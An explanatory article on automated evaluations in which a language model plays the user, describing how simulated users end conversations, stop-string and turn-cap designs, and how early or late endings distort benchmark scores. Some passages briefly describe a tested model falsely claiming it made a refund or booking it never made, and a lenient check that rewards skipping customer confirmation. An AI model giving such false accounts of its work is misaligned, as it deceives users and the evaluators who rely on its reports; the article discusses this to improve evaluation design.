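# Using a language model as the user in automated evaluations: ending conversations, conversation history and circular evaluation

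## What an evaluation loop with a simulated user is

An evaluation loop with a simulated user is a test in which one language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) plays a person who wants something, and a second language model tries to help. The two exchange messages, and when the conversation ends, a program or another model scores the outcome. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction among the fields that now use such tests.

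The simpler way to test a language model is to ask it a question and mark the answer. That works as long as the question contains everything the answer depends on, but for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf, it often doesn't. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an airline passenger who wants to change a flight. The airline doesn't allow changes to that class of ticket, but the passenger bought it less than 24 hours ago, so the assistant can cancel it and book another. On hearing this, the passenger decides just to cancel. No single prompt could test this, because the right action depends on a choice the passenger makes only after the assistant has looked up the ticket and explained the options. Yao and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks for such assistants mostly supplied all the information at the start.

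*τ²-Bench* provides some evidence of how much the single-prompt format misses. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a set of phone-support problems and ran them in two ways. In one, the assistant controlled everything, including the customer's phone. In the other, it had to talk a simulated customer through the steps to perform on the phone. Success rates were around 20 percentage points lower in the second. The simulated customer's errors may explain some of that drop, but probably not most of it. Barres and colleagues put the customer's error rate at 16%, with critical errors at 6%.

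In some studies, people play the user. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, point out that such studies are expensive and slow, and hard to reproduce because participants tire and learn as they go. Experiments on live customers give large samples, but the experimenter cannot control who takes part, and a bad version of the system harms real customers. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, expected a participant to need 35 to 40 minutes for four shopping tasks from τ-bench. At that pace, one pass through the benchmark's 115 shopping tasks would take about 18 hours of human time, and eight passes would take more than 140. Yao and colleagues paid 23 cents per task for their simulated user at 2024 prices, plus 38 cents for the assistant.

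Recorded conversations are also cheap, but once the assistant replies differently from the one in the recording, the next recorded user message may no longer fit. In *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, Schatzmann and Young (2009) gave this as the reason for building simulators, since a system that learns by trying alternative paths through a conversation needs a partner that can respond to whichever path it takes.

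### The parts and how they fit together

The *simulated user* is the language model that plays the person. Its *goal* is a private instruction stating what the person wants and which facts they can give. The *tested model* is the assistant being evaluated. It can usually read and change an *environment*, such as a shop's order database, by calling functions known as *tools*. A *controller*, an ordinary program, passes messages between the two models and ends the run when it detects the simulated user's *termination signal*, or at a *turn cap* if no signal has come. Afterwards, either a *grader* (a language model that reads and scores the conversation) or an *outside check* (a test that doesn't rely on a model's judgment) produces the result.

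In outline, the controller runs this:

```
history = [opening line]      # messages, which both models can read
log     = []                  # tool calls and results, tested model only
reason  = "turn cap reached"

for turn in 1 .. turn_cap:
    message = simulated_user(goal, history)
    history += message
    if message contains the termination signal:
        reason = "simulated user ended it"
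        break
    step = tested_model(rules, history, log)
    while step is a tool call:
        log += step, environment.run(step)
        step = tested_model(rules, history, log)
    history += step           # a reply to the user

score = check(environment, history, answer_key)
```

Implementations differ in the details. For instance, Yao and colleagues limit the tested model to 30 actions, counting tool calls as well as messages.

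In notation, let G be the goal, aₜ the tested model's latest message, uₜ the simulated user's answer to it, and Hₜ₋₁ all the earlier pairs of messages. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes the simulated user's turn essentially as in the first line below. The second line is the counterpart for the tested model, where P is the model's standing instructions and Lₜ is the log of its tool calls and their results.

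```
uₜ    ~  p_user( · | G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ )
aₜ₊₁  ~  p_test( · | P, Hₜ, Lₜ )
```

The sign "~" marks a random draw from the distribution on its right, and the vertical bar separates the output from the model's input. G appears only in the first line, so the tested model gets information about what the person wants only from the messages in Hₜ, which leave out any wish the simulated user never states.

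Multiplying these probabilities turn by turn gives the probability of a whole conversation, and a benchmark score estimates the average result over conversations drawn in this way. The score therefore depends on p_user as well as p_test, so changing the simulated user can change the score even when the tested model stays the same. A person can also replace the simulated user without changing the rest of the evaluation. For example, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and kept the tested model and the scoring the same.

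### One shopping task from goal to score

τ-bench (the first letter is a Greek tau) comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The tested model receives a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database.

In one task, the simulated user plays Yusuf Rossi, whose zip code and order number are given in the goal. Rossi wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky, full-size keyboard with RGB lighting is in stock, Rossi will take one with no backlight. The goal also describes Rossi as detail-oriented and wanting everything "addressed in one go". The task includes an answer key, which is a single exchange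 call that covers both items.

| | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | The goal; all messages between the two models | The tool calls and their results; the database; the answer key |
| Tested model | The shop's policy; its tools and what they return; all messages | The goal; the answer key; any part of the database it has not looked up |
| Final check | The final database; the answer key; the tested model's messages to the user | Nothing relevant, but it ignores how the conversation went |

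Yao and colleagues print the whole conversation, with GPT-4o as the tested model. The simulated user opens by asking about "a couple of exchanges" on the order, and GPT-4o asks for an email address. The goal doesn't include one, so the simulated user improvises by declining to share it in chat and offering a name and zip code, which the policy also accepts. GPT-4o looks up the customer and asks which items to exchange, and the simulated user describes only the keyboard.

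GPT-4o then retrieves the order and the list of keyboards. The preferred model is out of stock. Two clicky full-size keyboards remain, one with no backlight and one with a white backlight. The simulated user picks the one with no backlight, as its goal instructs, and confirms. GPT-4o makes the exchange, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested" and books a refund of $3.17. The simulated user brings up the thermostat only after this exchange. GPT-4o finds a suitable one, gets a confirmation and calls the exchange tool again. The tool returns an error because it accepts only orders with the status "delivered". GPT-4o hands the case to a human agent, and the transcript ends.

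The score is a product of two yes-or-no conditions:

```
r = r_action × r_output
```

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the answer key would have produced. The second is 1 if the tested model's messages contain all the information the answer key lists, which the program checks by searching for exact strings. Rossi's task lists no such strings. In another task, a customer asks how much each of two options would save, and the messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". Rossi's order should have ended up with two exchanged items and, going by the listed prices, a refund of 16.63 dollars. It ended up with one exchanged item and a refund of 3.17 dollars, so r = 0.

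Yao and colleagues count this as a wrong decision by GPT-4o, because the policy allows one exchange call per order and requires the assistant to collect all the items first. That seems fair, since the opening message had mentioned more than one exchange. But GPT-4o was also somewhat unlucky, because the simulated user raised the items one at a time although it was instructed to get everything done in one go. If the user's second message had named both items, GPT-4o might well have put both into one call. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user approved the single exchange without knowing the rule, but reply that real customers don't know such rules either.

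They run each task several times because of this kind of chance variation. They set the simulated user's temperature (a setting for how random a model's output is) to 1.0 and the tested model's to 0.0, so much of the variation between runs should come from the simulated user. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. They then average the estimates over tasks. A model that succeeds in six of eight runs gets 0.75 for k = 1, 15/28 or about 0.54 for k = 2, and zero for k = 8. GPT-4o, the best model they tested in 2024, solved 61% of the shopping tasks in single runs, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

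The database comparison doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it works only if the goal leaves exactly one acceptable outcome. That is why the goal includes the clause about backlights. Without it, the white keyboard would have been an equally good choice, and the check would have failed a tested model that ordered it. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running every shopping task more than 40 times and inspecting those with little or no success, but they missed some. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, part of a public leaderboard for AI agents, lists known problems with the grading or the task description in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra has since added a broad set of fixes from outside users to the tasks. The check can also be too lenient. A tested model that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still gets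 full marks.

### From agendas to prompts

Simulated users are older than large language models. Early ones predicted the user's next move from the system's last move alone, and according to Schatzmann and Young they kept changing their goal and repeating themselves. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) proposed a remedy that became widely used. Its simulated user has a goal made up of constraints (a bar, in the centre, that serves beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). It also has an agenda, which is a stack of things still to say, with the most urgent on top. At the start, the program turns each constraint into an "inform" item and each request into a "request" item, and puts "bye" at the bottom.

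On each turn, the simulator takes one or more items off the top of the agenda and says them. The system's reply can add new items. In the printed example, the system mishears "beer" and offers a wine bar, so a correction goes on top of the agenda and comes out next. Once the system has given the phone number, only "bye" is left, and the simulator says goodbye. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020) applies the method to recommender systems and states explicitly that the dialogue ends when the agenda is empty.

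Schatzmann and colleagues wanted the simulator mainly for training. A typical training run took 60,000 simulated conversations. Afterwards, 40 people held 160 conversations with the trained system, and it recommended a correct venue in 145 of those conversations. So a crude simulated user, with hand-set parameters and no natural language, was enough to train a system that worked for people, at least for finding a bar in a fictitious town.

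*A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) kept the agenda for deciding what to say and added a neural network to put it into words. Prompted language models later replaced both parts. In τ-bench, the user's goal is a paragraph of plain English, and GPT-4 generates the user's messages from it. Balog and Zhai describe the gain as open-ended actions instead of a choice among predefined ones, with little of the manual engineering that older simulators needed.

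A prompted simulated user no longer has an explicit list of its open goals. It has to infer from the conversation so far which goals remain, and nothing in the program guarantees that it gets this right. Zheng and colleagues attribute forgotten goals and premature endings to the missing list, and their system gives the language model an agenda stack again.

### Where a model's judgement enters

In the 2007 simulator, bookkeeping determined when the conversation ended. In τ-bench, the language model playing the user writes a stop marker when it judges that it is finished, and the scoring program uses the database as it stands at that moment. The same model also decides what to say next, which in Rossi's case determined whether the tested model was told about one item or two before it acted.

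A language model can also fill a third role, grading. τ-bench grades by comparing databases instead, but many tasks leave no database to compare. τ²-Bench also allows criteria in ordinary language, such as whether the assistant diagnosed the cause of the problem. A language model usually judges criteria like these. It has preferences of its own, and it may be the same model that played the user or the one being tested. Seshadri and colleagues already used one model, GPT-4o, as both the simulated user and the tested model when they sorted τ-bench's shopping tasks by difficulty.

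## How a simulated user signals that the conversation is over

The controller has to detect when a conversation is over, and ordinary closing phrases are unreliable signals. A customer who writes "thanks", for example, may be about to ask for something else. Developers have therefore given simulated users explicit ways to end a conversation, or have moved the decision to a second model or to code. The design differences that matter most for scores are whether the tested model still receives the simulated user's last message and whether ending the conversation also counts as success at the task.

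### A stop string in the message

τ-bench's termination signal is a fixed string that no real customer would type, the word STOP between two groups of three hash signs. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, print a τ-bench-style prompt with the instruction. The simulated user should send the string once its goal is satisfied, "as a standalone message without anything else".

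The program does not enforce that last condition. Promptfoo's *Simulated User*, the manual page for a testing tool modelled on τ-bench, states that the stop string ends the conversation wherever it appears in a message, and that the controller checks for it before passing the message on. In the page's sample conversation, a traveller wants to fly from New York to Seattle and the assistant has started searching. The traveller then says they prefer direct flights but would accept one stop if it is cheaper, and ends the same message with the stop string. The assistant never receives this preference, and the conversation ends without a booking.

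A stricter controller accepts the marker only when it is the whole message. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in simulated conversations for training a system that picks which language model should answer each turn. If a message contains both a request and the marker, the conversation continues. But a marker with a stray full stop doesn't count either, so a simulated user that has finished may have to go on talking. The paper also has the grader compare the message with the marker and return a 1 or a 0 for "done" alongside its scores. A line of ordinary code could compare the two strings without any risk of misjudging them.

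### A booking lost to the stop string

Shim and colleagues give an example in which the tested model fails the task because the simulated user combines a reply with the stop string. The simulated user plays Olivia Gonzalez, who wants to fly from Dallas to Newark with one checked bag and no insurance, and to pay by credit card. The tested model repeats the details of the economy booking on flight HAT063 and asks for a "yes" before proceeding. The simulated user tells it to go ahead but puts the stop string at the end of the same message, so the conversation ends before the model can make the booking.

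With τ-bench's scoring, the rest follows mechanically:

1. The controller finds the stop string and ends the run without calling the tested model again.
2. The database still has no booking for Gonzalez.
3. The answer key includes one, so r_action = 0 and the score r is 0.

The tested model followed the benchmark's rules, which require an assistant to ask for confirmation before changing the database. An assistant that broke this rule and booked straight away would have passed, so in this run the stopping error biased the score in favour of the worse behaviour.

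Changing the order of steps in the controller would repair this particular case:

```
text, wants_to_end = split_off_stop_string(message)
if text is not empty:
    history += text
    let the tested model act and reply
if wants_to_end:
    end the run
```

Gonzalez's "go ahead" would now reach the tested model, which could make the booking before the run ended. This is only a partial fix, because if the card were declined and the tested model asked for another one, the simulated user could no longer answer.

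### A separate field

A controller can also request a structured reply from the simulated user, with the message in one field and the decision to stop in another. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing assistants, switched to this design. In an older version of its *User Simulation* documentation, the simulated user put a stop tag inside its message. In the newer version, the simulated user sets a field called "stop" to true, and the documentation advises developers to read that field "rather than scanning the message text". The reply also has a field for the simulated user's reasoning, which can help a developer find out why it stopped.

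With the field, the tested model can't receive a stray tag, a typing variation can't hide the signal, and a message that only mentions the tag can't trigger it. But if the simulated user makes a last request while signaling "stop", the tested model still doesn't receive it. In the sample code, each pass through the loop calls the tested model and then the simulated user, and the loop checks for the stop signal before the next pass, so it ends before delivering anything the simulated user wrote alongside the signal.

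The older sample code also set "goal_completed" to true whenever it found the tag, so a run counted as successful whenever the simulated user decided to leave. One newer sample also requires a recorded stop reason of "goal_completed", which excludes runs that reached the turn limit. Another still counts any true value in the stop field as a completed goal.

### Asking whether to end or continue

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones between people and chatbots. They gave their prompted simulated users this instruction: "Determine whether you wish to end this conversation." The model then produces either only an end marker or its next message. It receives the instruction only after turn 4, because the real conversations all contain at least four user turns. The controller stops every conversation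 after turn 10.

Presenting the two outputs as alternatives should make a message like Gonzalez's less likely, although the model still has to follow the format. But the model also has to choose between them on every turn, so small error rates add up. If it had a 5% chance of wrongly choosing to end each time, the chance of a wrong ending within six questions would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

In the experiment, how soon the simulated user ended the conversation depended on the model and on how the user was described. The real conversations averaged 7.0 user turns. Google's Gemma 3, told only that it was a human user, averaged 4.3, so it usually ended the conversation almost as soon as the controller allowed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 5.0 with the same generic description and 7.0 with a persona written to fit the task, although the stopping question was the same in both cases.

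### A second model that checks the goodbye

Shim and colleagues added an *ending verifier* to handle endings like Gonzalez's. When the simulated user produces the stop string, another model call receives the conversation so far and the latest message, and returns true if the user is really trying to leave. If it returns false, the controller deletes the string and the conversation continues.

The verifier's prompt has two rules. The first is that a message containing "please go ahead" never ends the conversation. This rule seems to have been added to handle the case above. The second is that a conversation is over only if the user is just thanking the assistant or wants to stop "out of anger". If any question or instruction remains, the conversation continues.

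A second component tracks what the simulated user has said. It splits the goal into pieces of information and checks off each piece when it is mentioned. If the simulated user tries to end the conversation before mentioning every piece, a language model adds the missing ones to the simulated user's message. This is close to the agenda of older simulators, except that a language model keeps track of the pieces.

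Together, the two checks test whether the user has said everything and whether the user is still waiting for something. Neither includes checking the database, so if the tested model falsely reports that it has made a booking and the simulated user thanks it, the ending can pass both. The verifier can also reject a genuine goodbye, and the simulated user then has to keep talking with nothing left to ask for.

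### Progress reports and a later ruling

EYT-Bench, a benchmark for open-ended personal conversations, replaces the single decision to stop with a running report. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, give the simulated user a final aim, and it labels its progress towards that aim with each message as "not started", "in progress" or "achieved". The controller keeps a counter k:

```
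k = k + 1   if the new label is "achieved"
k = 0       otherwise
end the run if k = 2, or after 10 turns
```

Requiring two "achieved" reports in a row prevents a single hasty report from ending the conversation. After the first, the controller still passes the simulated user's message to the tested model, so any request in it gets a reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the simulated user can go back to "in progress", which resets the counter to zero. The tested model doesn't answer the message that comes with the second "achieved", but by then the message is more likely to be a thank-you. Conversations lasted about 7.8 turns on average, and the shortest took four.

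After the conversation, a grader reads the whole transcript and decides whether the tested model meaningfully helped the user reach the aim. The share of conversations that pass is the *final-intent completion rate*. On one of the benchmark's two sets of personas, it ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.5 to 90% for a version of Gemma 4. The simulated user's "achieved" ends the conversation, but the grader decides whether it passes. This is better than counting the simulated user's report as the result, but the grade is not fully independent of that report, because the same Gemini model plays the user and grades the transcript in the main results.

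### Rules in code

Something other than the simulated user can also decide when the conversation ends. DeepEval's *Stopping Logic* describes a testing tool that lets the developer write a function that runs during the conversation and returns "proceed" or "end", with an optional reason. Without such a function, the tool ends the conversation when it has met an expected outcome written into the test case.

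Rules in code take little compute and give consistent answers, but a flawed rule repeats its mistake every time. One of DeepEval's examples ends the conversation when the assistant's latest message contains "confirmation number". An assistant that writes "I can't give you a confirmation number yet" would trigger it, as would one that asks the customer for the confirmation number of an existing booking. Another example ends the conversation once the assistant has called a refund tool. This is a more reliable sign because it depends on an action rather than a phrase. But the code checks only the tool's name, so a call that returned an error would count, and a customer who wanted two refunds would get only one.

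If the function doesn't handle a case and returns nothing, the tool treats this as "proceed", so the conversation may run to the turn limit.

The designs would treat Gonzalez's last message, an instruction to go ahead combined with a signal to stop, as follows.

| Design | What happens to the message | Can the tested model still book? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop string anywhere in the text (Promptfoo) | The run ends before delivery | No |
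| Marker must be the whole message (Zhang and colleagues) | The controller delivers it as an ordinary message | Yes |
| Separate field, with the sample loop (Strands Agents) | The run ends before delivery | No |
| End-or-continue question (Liu and colleagues) | The model has to choose between the two | Only if it chooses to continue |
| Ending verifier (Shim and colleagues) | The controller deletes the string and delivers the rest | Yes |
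| Two "achieved" reports in a row (Gong and colleagues) | The controller delivers it if this is the first report | Usually |
| Code that waits for the booking call (DeepEval) | The controller delivers it, since no call has happened yet | Yes |

### What the prompt asks the model to judge

Whatever form the signal takes, the simulated user needs instructions on when to send it. The three prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote for different kinds of conversation show how much the wording of those instructions can vary.

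In general chat, the simulated user should leave when all its aims "have been fully satisfied", or when it can't reasonably raise any more of them. In online shopping, it may leave once it believes "that sufficient information has been obtained", without waiting for further confirmation or actions. The medical version is the strictest, because the simulated patient must first make sure that the doctor has addressed its goals clearly and accurately, that the advice is explicit and actionable, and that no questions remain.

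The shopping prompt makes sense for a customer who wants to know when a parcel will arrive, because the information is the goal. It works badly for a customer who wants a refund, because that customer could leave after hearing how refunds work but before getting one. Zhang and colleagues score these conversations against a checklist of what the assistant did, so leaving early may have only a limited effect on their scores. The same instruction in a τ-bench prompt would produce failures that had little to do with the tested model.

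The wording "Once you believe" also makes the simulated user judge success, which it is poorly placed to do. It sees only the messages, so its only evidence that a refund has gone through is the tested model's own account. If the tested model writes that the refund is on its way but never calls the refund tool, the simulated user will probably end the conversation as if the goal had been met. τ-bench would catch this when it compares databases, but the older Strands code would have recorded the goal as completed. The medical prompt calls for more care, but the problem is worse there because the simulated patient must check that the advice is accurate while another rule forbids it to correct the doctor.

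Many prompts also let the simulated user leave when the goal appears impossible. In the shopping prompt, it can leave when the assistant explicitly says it can't process the request any further. The simulated user can't see the company's policy, so here too it has to rely on what the tested model says. Even when a refusal is correct, there may be another option. For example, the τ-bench passenger whose ticket can't be changed can still cancel it. If the simulated user left at the first refusal, the evaluation wouldn't show whether the assistant would have offered to cancel the ticket.

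Simulations represent running out of patience least well of all the criteria for ending a conversation. Liu and colleagues come closest with the word "wish", because a person can wish to end a conversation for any reason. Strands Agents lets developers give a persona a low patience level, but the suggested stopping instruction still covers only reaching the goal. Shim and colleagues simulate customers who grow angrier with each delay or failure, and their verifier accepts anger as a reason to leave. However, their tracking component still makes these customers supply every piece of information first. Their results therefore show how assistants cope with angry messages, but provide much less evidence about how often customers would leave.

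### Endings the simulated user doesn't choose

If the simulated user never signals the end, the turn cap ends the run. Tools count turns differently, so equal numbers can mean different limits. MASEval, a library for building benchmarks, counts the simulated user's messages, including the opening one, and allows only one by default (MASEval documentation, *User*). Promptfoo allows ten turns by default, not counting any history the developer supplies in advance. τ-bench's limit of 30 actions includes tool calls. Strands Agents recommends three to five turns for simple questions and eight to 15 for complex tasks.

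A cap is necessary because two language models can keep each other going indefinitely. In one conversation from Shim and colleagues, a customer called James Kovacs wants to return a bookshelf, but the order's status doesn't allow it. The assistant says it will check with its team and get back to him soon, but it can't contact a team, and it can act only when a new message arrives. The simulated user thanks it and says it will wait, and the assistant repeats the promise. They continue like this for several turns, after a real customer would have left, with remarks about cameras and winter sports in between.

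Shim and colleagues count a run as a failure if it reaches τ-bench's 30-step limit without success. GPT-4.1-mini failed this way in 1% of runs with cooperative customers and 6% of runs with customers who kept digressing. For the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, the rates were 14% and 31%. Some of the extra failures may be due to the added chatter rather than a weaker ability to do the task.

Shim and colleagues' more convincing evidence that 30 steps were enough comes from a test in which they raised the limit to 50 for two weak models on a set of travel-booking tasks. Some scores rose and others fell, but the gap between cooperative and difficult customers mostly remained. They also point out that the average run used fewer than 30 steps, but this is weak evidence because the average of runs capped at 30 can't exceed 30.

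The tested model can end a conversation too. In τ-bench, it can hand the customer to a human agent, as GPT-4o did with Yusuf Rossi's thermostat. In a preliminary experiment with 240 runs per condition, Shim and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini did this 17 times with cooperative customers, 58 times with customers who asked for unavailable services, and 87 times with impatient ones. They then removed the hand-over tool from the main experiment, along with the eight tasks where a hand-over was the right answer. This kept the scores from depending mainly on how readily each model hands customers over, but it also meant that the main experiment couldn't measure this behaviour, which a company would want to know about before using an assistant with angry customers.

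A refusal in words is harder for a program to detect than a hand-over, because it involves no tool call. The conversation continues after a refusal unless the simulated user leaves or a rule in code recognises the refusal. DeepEval's documentation includes a crude rule of this kind, which ends the run when the assistant's last two messages both contain "I don't know".

Finally, a run can crash because a connection fails or the simulated user produces a reply that the controller can't read. Promptfoo ends the conversation on any error. MASEval allows the simulator up to three attempts to produce a valid reply, and Gong and colleagues mark failures in generating a user's final aim so that they can retry them. Such failures aren't evidence about the tested model, but unreadable output from the tested model is, since an assistant that can't follow the required format can't do the job. Shim and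 colleagues counted 68 of these format errors for GPT-4.1-nano across 628 τ-bench runs with cooperative customers, and none for the larger Qwen3-235b.

### Recording why the run ended

A final score doesn't show why a conversation ended. For example, a booking may be missing from the database because the assistant refused, the simulated user left early, the conversation reached the cap or the connection dropped. The controller has to record the reason when the conversation ends, because working it out later from the transcript would often take guesswork.

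MASEval's record of how a conversation ended is a good example to follow. It stores a reason for termination, the stop string that triggered it (if any), whether the simulated user stopped the conversation, the number of turns used and the maximum allowed. Separate fields help when two conditions coincide. If a simulated user says goodbye on its last permitted turn, it has both finished and reached the turn limit, and a single label would record only one of these. MASEval also requires developers who set a stop string to supply a written condition for using it, so the test record can include both the condition and the string.

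If the tested model contacts the user through a tool after the user has left, the library raises an error by default. A developer can instead supply a standard reply, such as a notice that the user is no longer available and that the assistant should proceed with what it knows. The reply avoids a crash but changes the task, because the assistant may act on a guess where it would otherwise have asked.

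The reasons runs end can change how two models compare. Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 runs. All 40 of the first model's failures ended with the simulated user saying goodbye and the database in the wrong state, but 15 of the second model's 40 failures were dropped connections. Without those 15 runs, the second model's success rate is 60 out of 85, or 71%, compared with 60% for the first. Leaving out runs that hit the turn cap would be much harder to justify, since some of them happen because the model keeps repeating itself. Those runs should stay in the main score, with their number reported next to it.

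## Stopping too early or too late, and what it does to the score

A simulated user stops too early if it leaves while the tested model still needs information from it or has work left to do, and too late if it keeps sending messages after a person with the same goal would have left. Both errors are common, and which is more common seems to depend on the goal. Models prompted to play people in open-ended chats tend to stop too late, while models given long lists of instructions often leave before finishing them.

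### Predicting where real conversations ended

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict when a real person would end a conversation. The researchers used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between people and chatbots. They gave each model a short summary of what the person wanted and the conversation so far, and the model could either write the next user message or produce an end marker. They then compared where the model produced the marker with where people had actually stopped.

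In this test, the model always continues from what the person really wrote, so a strange message it produces at one turn doesn't affect the next.

The score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's endings that match a real ending, and recall R, the share of real endings that the model matches.

```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

F1 stays low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't score well by ending only the few conversations where its confidence is high. For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 8% give an F1 of about 15 on a scale of 0 to 100.

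The prompted assistants did badly, although all were instructed to produce the marker once the person's aim seemed fulfilled. GPT-4o scored 1.4, two small Llama models 3.5 each, and GPT-4o-mini 15.3. GPT-4o-mini missed most of the real endings, but when it did end a conversation, the person had usually stopped there too. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on real people's messages, scored 63.5.

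Naous and colleagues think assistant training is the cause, since it teaches a model to keep helping. They have some direct evidence. The same training on user messages gave an F1 of 57.0 when they started from a model with assistant training, and 63.5 when they started from one without it. But 57.0 is still far above any prompted assistant's score, so training on real user messages seems to matter more than the starting model.

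The score of 63.5 is hard to judge. People leave conversations for reasons that don't appear in the text, such as a phone call, so no model could get every ending right. The study didn't measure how well people can guess where strangers' conversations ended, and that score would have given a realistic upper limit.

### How many simulated conversations end at all

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured stopping in newer models, this time in live conversations. The researchers took 2,000 goals from real chatbot conversations and ran each simulated user four times per goal, with Qwen3.5-9B as the assistant. Each goal had one to seven subgoals, such as asking for sources on a topic. The researchers counted how often the simulated user produced its end marker within its limit of six messages. A grader also estimated what share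 of the subgoals the simulated user had conveyed.

| Simulated user | Ended, all goals | Ended, one subgoal | Ended, seven subgoals | Subgoals conveyed, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (prompted) | 21.8% | 31% | 8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (prompted) | 45.5% | 71% | 24% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (prompted) | 49.8% | 72% | 30% | 79.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (prompted) | 63.5% | 80% | 42% | 86.1% |
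| Qwen3.5-9B (prompted) | 91.1% | 91% | 91% | 79.2% |
| UserLM-8b (trained) | 37.5% | 68% | 13% | 64.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 (trained) | 82.8% | 98% | 66% | 88.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro tends to stop too late. When it had only one subgoal, it conveyed that subgoal in 95% of conversations but ended only 31% of them. So in at least 64% of these conversations, it had made its only request and still hadn't ended the conversation by its sixth message. Across all goals, 57% of its messages only repeated subgoals it had already mentioned, compared with 33% for real users, who sometimes ask again because an answer is poor.

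Qwen3.5-9B has the opposite problem. It ends some conversations too early, which is easy to miss because it ends such a high share of them. On goals with seven subgoals, it ended 91% of conversations but conveyed only 66% of the subgoals on average. A complete conversation counts as 100%, so at most 66% of the conversations can have been complete, and it must have ended at least 25% of them before conveying every subgoal.

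A conversation can be incomplete even if the simulated user didn't end it early. On goals with seven subgoals, UserLM-8b conveyed only 47% of the subgoals but ended just 13% of the conversations. Most of the incomplete ones must have reached the six-message limit.

The limit also explains part of the decline from one subgoal to seven, since a person with seven things to ask might need more than six messages. Gul and colleagues count every real conversation as ended, whatever its length, so the 100% they list for people isn't a fair target for the simulated users.

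UserLM-8b's score of 63.5 on the PRISM test can't be compared with its 37.5% here. The PRISM score, an F1, measures whether the model stops where a particular person did, given that person's own messages. The share of ended conversations measures only whether the model stops within six messages, in a conversation it partly wrote. A program that left every conversation after its first message would get 100% here but do poorly on PRISM, because it would miss every later ending. For the same reason, the difference between GPT-4o's 1.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol's 49.8% doesn't show how much prompted models have improved at stopping.

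### Early stops when the goal is a list of instructions

*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which the tested model answers questions using a database of hospital records. The simulated user, Gemini 2.0 Flash, has to open with a vague question and reveal its conditions a few at a time. Before ending the conversation with a fixed string, it also has to ask the tested model to double-check its answer.

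After each conversation, a second language model, the *validator*, uses the answer key to check the transcript for mistakes by the simulated user. If it finds one, the controller repeats the run, whether or not the tested model succeeded. Of the errors that forced a repeat, 19.5% were premature endings, in which the simulated user sent the stop string before revealing everything the tested model needed.

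The problem is probably larger than that figure suggests. Another 41.8% of the errors were omitted conditions, in which the simulated user failed to give some detail before the conversation ended. The two categories, which together make up 61% of the errors, are hard to separate because in both the user has left and the tested model lacks information. These percentages are shares of errors, so they don't measure how many conversations ended early.

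The errors occurred even though another model call checked each message before the tested model received it. Lee and colleagues found that when the simulated user corrected a mistake that this check had caught, it often made a different one, because it had to satisfy so many rules at once.

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) used much longer instructions, averaging about 929 words. Each of its 500 goals describes a trip to book in 11 to 38 steps. The simulated user might have to ask for a hotel room on Monday, then on Tuesday if Monday is full, and then for a train on whichever day it got the room. A script determined in advance which bookings would fail, so nearly every departure from the expected sequence was the simulated user's mistake.

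Qwen3 235B, simulating the user with a plain prompt, failed to carry out its instructions in 137 of 500 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the mistakes in those runs and flagged early termination 136 times. When the simulated user also had to write down its progress at every turn, 34 runs failed, and the grader flagged early termination 34 times.

This doesn't mean that early stopping caused nearly every failure, because the grader's definition covers any conversation that ends before the simulated user has completed all the tasks in its goal. Suppose the simulated user gives up on a taxi after trying three of the five permitted car models, books everything else and says goodbye. The conversation fits the definition, but the mistake happened much earlier. The grader also flagged skipped or misordered steps 152 times in the same 137 runs, so many of the early endings may have resulted from those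 errors. Teja and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the grader's labels against human ones.

### Training a simulated user to stop

The simplest way to train a simulated user to end conversations is to make ending one of its possible outputs. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT. A conversation with K user messages gives K + 1 training examples. In the first K, the model learns to produce the user's next message from a summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. In the last, the input includes the assistant's final reply, and the correct output is an end token, a special symbol the researchers added to the model's vocabulary.

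The conversations yielded 1,047,930 examples in total, so about one example in three taught the model to stop.

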